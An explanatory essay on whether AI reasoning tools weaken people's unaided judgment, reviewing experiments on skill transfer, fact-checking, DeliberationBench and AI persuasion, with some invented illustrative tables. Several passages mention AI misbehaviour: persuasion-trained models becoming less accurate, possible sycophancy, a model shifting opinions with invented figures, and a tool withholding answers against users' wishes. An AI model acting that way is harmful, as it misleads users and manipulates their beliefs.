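A reasoning tool that makes people more accurate while they use it could still defeat its purpose if it leaves them worse at judging without it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to take the tool away and test people again.

### Before, during and after

In a full test, researchers measure how well people judge without AI, let them work with it for a while, and then measure how well they judge new questions without it. They also need comparison groups, because people improve with practice whether or not they have AI.

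Suppose a ministry randomly divides its officials into three groups and scores them on whether they can tell which claims in AI companies' reports are well supported. The figures are invented.

| Group | Before, unaided | During | Two weeks later, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an AI assistant that gives verdicts | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| Practises without AI | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| Does unrelated work | 60% | – | 60% |

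The first group's accuracy rises by 25 points while it has the assistant, and a ministry that stopped measuring then would probably buy the assistant for everyone. Two weeks later, these officials score 15 points lower than those who practised without AI. Comparison with the third group shows that the first group lost five points of skill and would have gained another ten from the practice that the assistant replaced.

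Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, defines two quantities for tests like this:

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after using AI − later unaided accuracy after the comparison activity

tool-removal cost = current accuracy with the tool − current accuracy without it

In the example, the transfer effect is −15 points compared with practice and −5 points compared with unrelated work. If the officials would still score 85% with the assistant, taking it away lowers their score by 30 points.

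A large drop in scores when a tool is taken away doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill. In Trattner's example, people tested without AI score 70% if they used it earlier, 70% if they practised without it and 60% if they did neither. The AI users have learned as much as those who practised without it, even though they would score 20 points higher with the tool.

Trattner recommends waiting perhaps 7–14 days before testing people, and using new claims, because people may only remember the answers to old ones. The questions also have to be equally hard in each phase. Most experiments so far have met only some of these conditions, and many tested people within minutes of removing the AI.

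### A chatbot and a tutor in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students solved practice problems and then took an exam without notes or AI. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints but not the answer. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes.

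The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports the control group's average scores and each tool's estimated effect, which together imply these results.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same as those of the control group, which used books.

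The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the loss. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Logical errors were by far the more common kind, but when the chatbot made them often on a practice problem, the harm on the matching exam problem wasn't significantly greater. Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a crutch, which would be even easier with one that was always right.

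Students with the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. A company that asked its users whether a reasoning tool was improving their judgment could get equally misleading answers.

It isn't clear how much of the difference in results came from giving hints instead of answers, because the tutor also had the correct solutions and the chatbot didn't. Students took each exam in the same session as the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference lasted.

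### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill people need to oversee AI. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was also not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which someone checking an AI's program has to do. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to find errors by running into more of them and fixing them.

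Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to find their mistakes averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so programmers who were more eager to learn may have asked better questions.

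The experiment shows that people can fail to gain a skill, but it doesn't show that they lose one they already have. It is therefore more relevant to ministry recruits who use AI from their first day than to staff who learned to read safety reports without it.

### Arithmetic, reading and logic

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, participants worked on three easy fraction problems alone, then eleven with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. In a smaller trial on reading comprehension, which is closer to judging a report, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

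An earlier fractions trial found a bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers. The larger trial instead screened people using the unaided problems at the start.

In the larger trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications. Both groups had done about equally well at the start, so a difference in ability is less likely to explain the gap, though people again chose how to use the AI.

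These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants lost access to the AI without warning just before the final questions. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. The trials may therefore have measured willingness to try more than ability. An official making an important decision has a stronger reason to keep going, but also needs persistence to read a 186-page risk report.

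*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the cost of AI help on logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse after the AI was gone. Their later skill was more closely associated with how much reasoning they still did themselves than with how often they asked. This fits the results from the programmers and suggests that changing what an assistant does for people may do more good than limiting how many questions they can ask it.

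Not every experiment found harm. In one by Karny and colleagues, included in Trattner's review, AI improved people's choices in a changing situation. The researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning once the help ended.

### Judging what is true

News is a better test of reasoning tools than fractions, because fact-checkers exist to help people judge it. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) asked 80 people to judge whether news items, each with a headline and an image, were real or fake. Participants were right about 60% of the time at first and about 90% after discussing the items with an AI. When they judged new items without the AI, their accuracy was back to about 60%.

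*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the team's four-week follow-up, found that AI improved people's performance by 21% while they used it, but their accuracy on new items without it fell by 15.3% over the four weeks. As Trattner points out, no group went through the same four weeks without AI, so fatigue or harder items might explain the fall. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, did not detectably improve. The follow-up is weak evidence that the AI made people worse at spotting fake news, and neither study found any sign that it made them better.

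People can also stop judging answers for themselves while they still have the tool. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The result shows that having a person approve an AI's answers provides much less protection than it seems to. It doesn't show that participants were incapable of finding the right answers, because following an AI that is usually right can be sensible.

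A poor fact-checker can harm people's judgment immediately. Trattner cites a study by DeVerna and colleagues in which fact-checks from an imperfect language model made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while the fact-checks were visible.

### Evidence from everyday use

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show the effects of years of use. The most discussed workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before.

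*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. Other changes over the same period could also have lowered the detection rate.

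A much larger study followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. Trattner reports that it estimated higher homework scores after students adopted AI but lower scores on exams taken without it. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern over a far shorter period. But the larger study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so its result depends on assumptions about how they would have done if they had adopted it at another time or not at all.

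Anthropic's 2026 study of real conversations looked for users giving up their own judgment to AI. Such studies can identify people who hand over a decision, but they can't show how well those people would have decided alone. Researchers would have to follow some of the same users and test them without AI to measure that.

### Designs that protected skill

The tutor in Turkey kept students from falling behind, but other designs have done better. In later work described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung gave all students the same AI tutor but personalised the order of the practice problems for some of them. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. The AI chose what to practise, but the students still did the practice. A tool for officials could do the same by choosing which safety claims a trainee should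 check next, based on her mistakes so far.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports gains. Some instructors built Socratic coaches, which ask guiding questions and withhold final answers. Others built assistants that explained course material on request or generated practice exams. The overall result is therefore stronger evidence for AI that a teacher has adapted to a course than for Socratic questioning in particular.

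*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports a pilot of Socratic AI in a research methods and statistics course, which found no measurable gain in students' general reasoning on a standard critical-thinking test. Students tended to use the AI to validate their work, and the course did not separately assess how well they could criticise what it told them. The paper suggests that one semester may be too short for reasoning skills to carry over to new subjects. But van Gelder's pooled studies of argument-mapping courses found large gains on such tests in one semester, so too little practice in analysing arguments may explain the result better than too little time.

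Explanations can also be designed to teach. Trattner cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which an AI recommended exercises. People later made better choices on their own if the AI had contrasted its recommendation with an alternative instead of just defending it. An official might learn more from "this test is weaker than it looks, because the model could have recognised it" than from a list of reasons the report is unreliable.

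AI generally did the most harm where it could do the task that people were supposed to be learning. This raises a concern about AI forecasters and fact-checkers that give only a final judgment.

### DeliberationBench

AI can also change what people believe about a question without changing how well they judge the next one. It is hard to say whether such a change is good for political questions, which often have no agreed answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the changes that AI causes with those that occur in deliberative polls, without deciding which opinions are right. FLF and the Cosmos Institute, which both fund reasoning tools, helped pay for the work.

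In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues used results from four such polls in the United States, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbots.

They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each of them a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

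For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the conversations with the average change in the earlier poll. The two were positively related for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but not for the travel conversations. This suggests that talking about the subject changed people's opinions in roughly the way that deliberation had, and that simply using a chatbot did not.

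A positive relationship leaves room for a lot of divergence, as an invented example shows.

| | Average shift in the poll | Shift with model A | Shift with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Proposal 2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Proposal 3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Both models have a correlation of 1 with the poll. Model A moves people in the same direction as deliberation but half as far. Model B makes people more favourable to every proposal, including the one that deliberation made less popular. Anyone using the benchmark therefore has to look at individual proposals too. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, particularly those that would benefit the model's developer.

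Deliberation in the polls had reduced the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while talking to a model left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason, because a flattering model challenges its user less than a neighbour with opposing views would, but they didn't test this.

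### What the standard assumes

The benchmark assumes that people's opinions are better after a deliberative poll than before it, or at least formed in a fairer way. This is plausible, since participants usually learn something and hear from people who disagree with them. But somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and a biased briefing would make a model with the same bias score well. The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and the polls on chatbots date from 2023.

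A model can also match the polls for bad reasons. If deliberation had moved people towards a carbon target through good arguments, a model that moved them the same way by inventing figures would score just as well on the benchmark. Conversely, a model could move people away from the poll's result by giving them an important fact missing from the briefing. For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark.

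It is more useful as a warning. If a new version of a model made its users more hostile to AI regulation, whereas deliberation had made people more favourable to it, the official would want to know before asking the model about licensing. But she couldn't infer from a good score that she would judge the next proposal any better, because participants gave opinions only on proposals from the topic they had been assigned.

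### Persuasion and correction

The models in DeliberationBench were told to discuss a topic, and they moved opinions less than models in earlier research that were told to persuade. That earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), also found that training that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. If that trade-off holds for newer models, a company that rewards its model for changing minds will tend to get one that misinforms people. Finnveden's proposal to compare how well a model argues for true and false claims would help detect this, especially if testers also checked the facts the model used.

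AI persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), found that conversations with AI produced a lasting drop in people's belief in conspiracy theories. Critics of reasoning tools should take this seriously, because such beliefs are known to be hard to change.

But someone who has stopped believing in one conspiracy theory may be no better at recognising another, just as the participants in the fake-news experiment were no better at judging new items. A model that can talk people out of a false belief can probably also talk them into one, and people who can't judge the model's arguments depend on its developer to use its persuasiveness well.

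Users' impressions of a model offer little protection against its influence. DeliberationBench found no significant overall difference in how six models affected participants' opinions, even though participants rated the models very differently for accuracy, persuasiveness and enjoyment. GPT-5 scored lower than the others on most of these ratings.

### Making people answer first

One proposed remedy is to have people commit to a view before they see the AI's. Trattner wants researchers to compare two versions of a fact-checker. The first gives its verdict and explanation immediately. The second shows the evidence and asks the user to decide before revealing the same verdict and explanation. The second version would show the official the risk report's passages about hidden abilities and ask whether they support the company's conclusion before offering an opinion. Trattner's paper doesn't report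 a result from this comparison.

A small study of data science students, *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), gives some support to the idea. The students practised by writing hints and later took a test. Among those with similar prior knowledge, the average score was 4.75 for students who saw an AI's hint at once, 5.67 for those who wrote their own before seeing the AI's, and 5.70 for those who had no AI. Writing first seems to have prevented the lower scores that came with seeing the AI's hint at once, but each group had only 15–20 students, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The students who wrote first also spent more time on the exercise than the others and still did no better than those without AI.

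A larger experiment found the opposite of what its designers expected. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 higher, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two AI groups was just short of significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.066).

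These results are compatible because Fischer and colleagues made students wait but didn't ask them to answer anything first. Many students then sent the tutor a burst of long questions. The study period also included no exercise that the tutor could complete for them, so they could use it only to understand the text. Making people answer first is most likely to help when the AI would otherwise do the part they need to practise. If an official only wants to know what a technical term means, making her guess first probably wastes her time.

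### Whether people would use such tools

People may prefer tools that spare them effort. Shen and Tamkin had to change their recruitment platform because so many participants in the group told not to use AI used it anyway. In their first pilot, 35% broke the rule, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. If a quarter of paid participants use AI against the rules in an hour-long study, a public fact-checker that makes readers do some of the work will probably lose them to one that doesn't.

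Liu and colleagues doubt that Socratic modes and limits on use will help much, because users will still be tempted to hand over work. They want developers to train models to support users' long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. Such training would count as alignment even on Christiano's narrow definition if users want to stay capable. But if users would rather have the answer, a model that withholds it is overriding their wishes for their own good.

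The "angels-on-the-shoulder" that Forethought proposes could help with part of this problem. These assistants would help people act as they would want to on reflection, though Forethought warns that similar systems could constrain or manipulate users. A user who wanted to stay in practice could tell the assistant to ask for her opinion first on certain subjects, and could change the setting later. This respects her choice, but it helps only people who already worry about losing their judgment, and the students in Turkey hadn't noticed that they were learning less.

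Employers can go further, because they decide how their staff work. Suppose a ministry's officials check 200 claims a month with an AI fact-checker, and judging a claim unaided takes 12 minutes. Requiring them to do this before every verdict would take 40 hours a month, while requiring it for 20 randomly chosen claims would take four hours.

The ministry could score those judgments once the facts were known, which would give it 240 unaided results a year. That is enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% from one year to the next, but not a fall to 67%. Nobody yet knows whether judging one claim in ten unaided is enough practice to keep the skill, but the ministry would see it in the scores if it wasn't.
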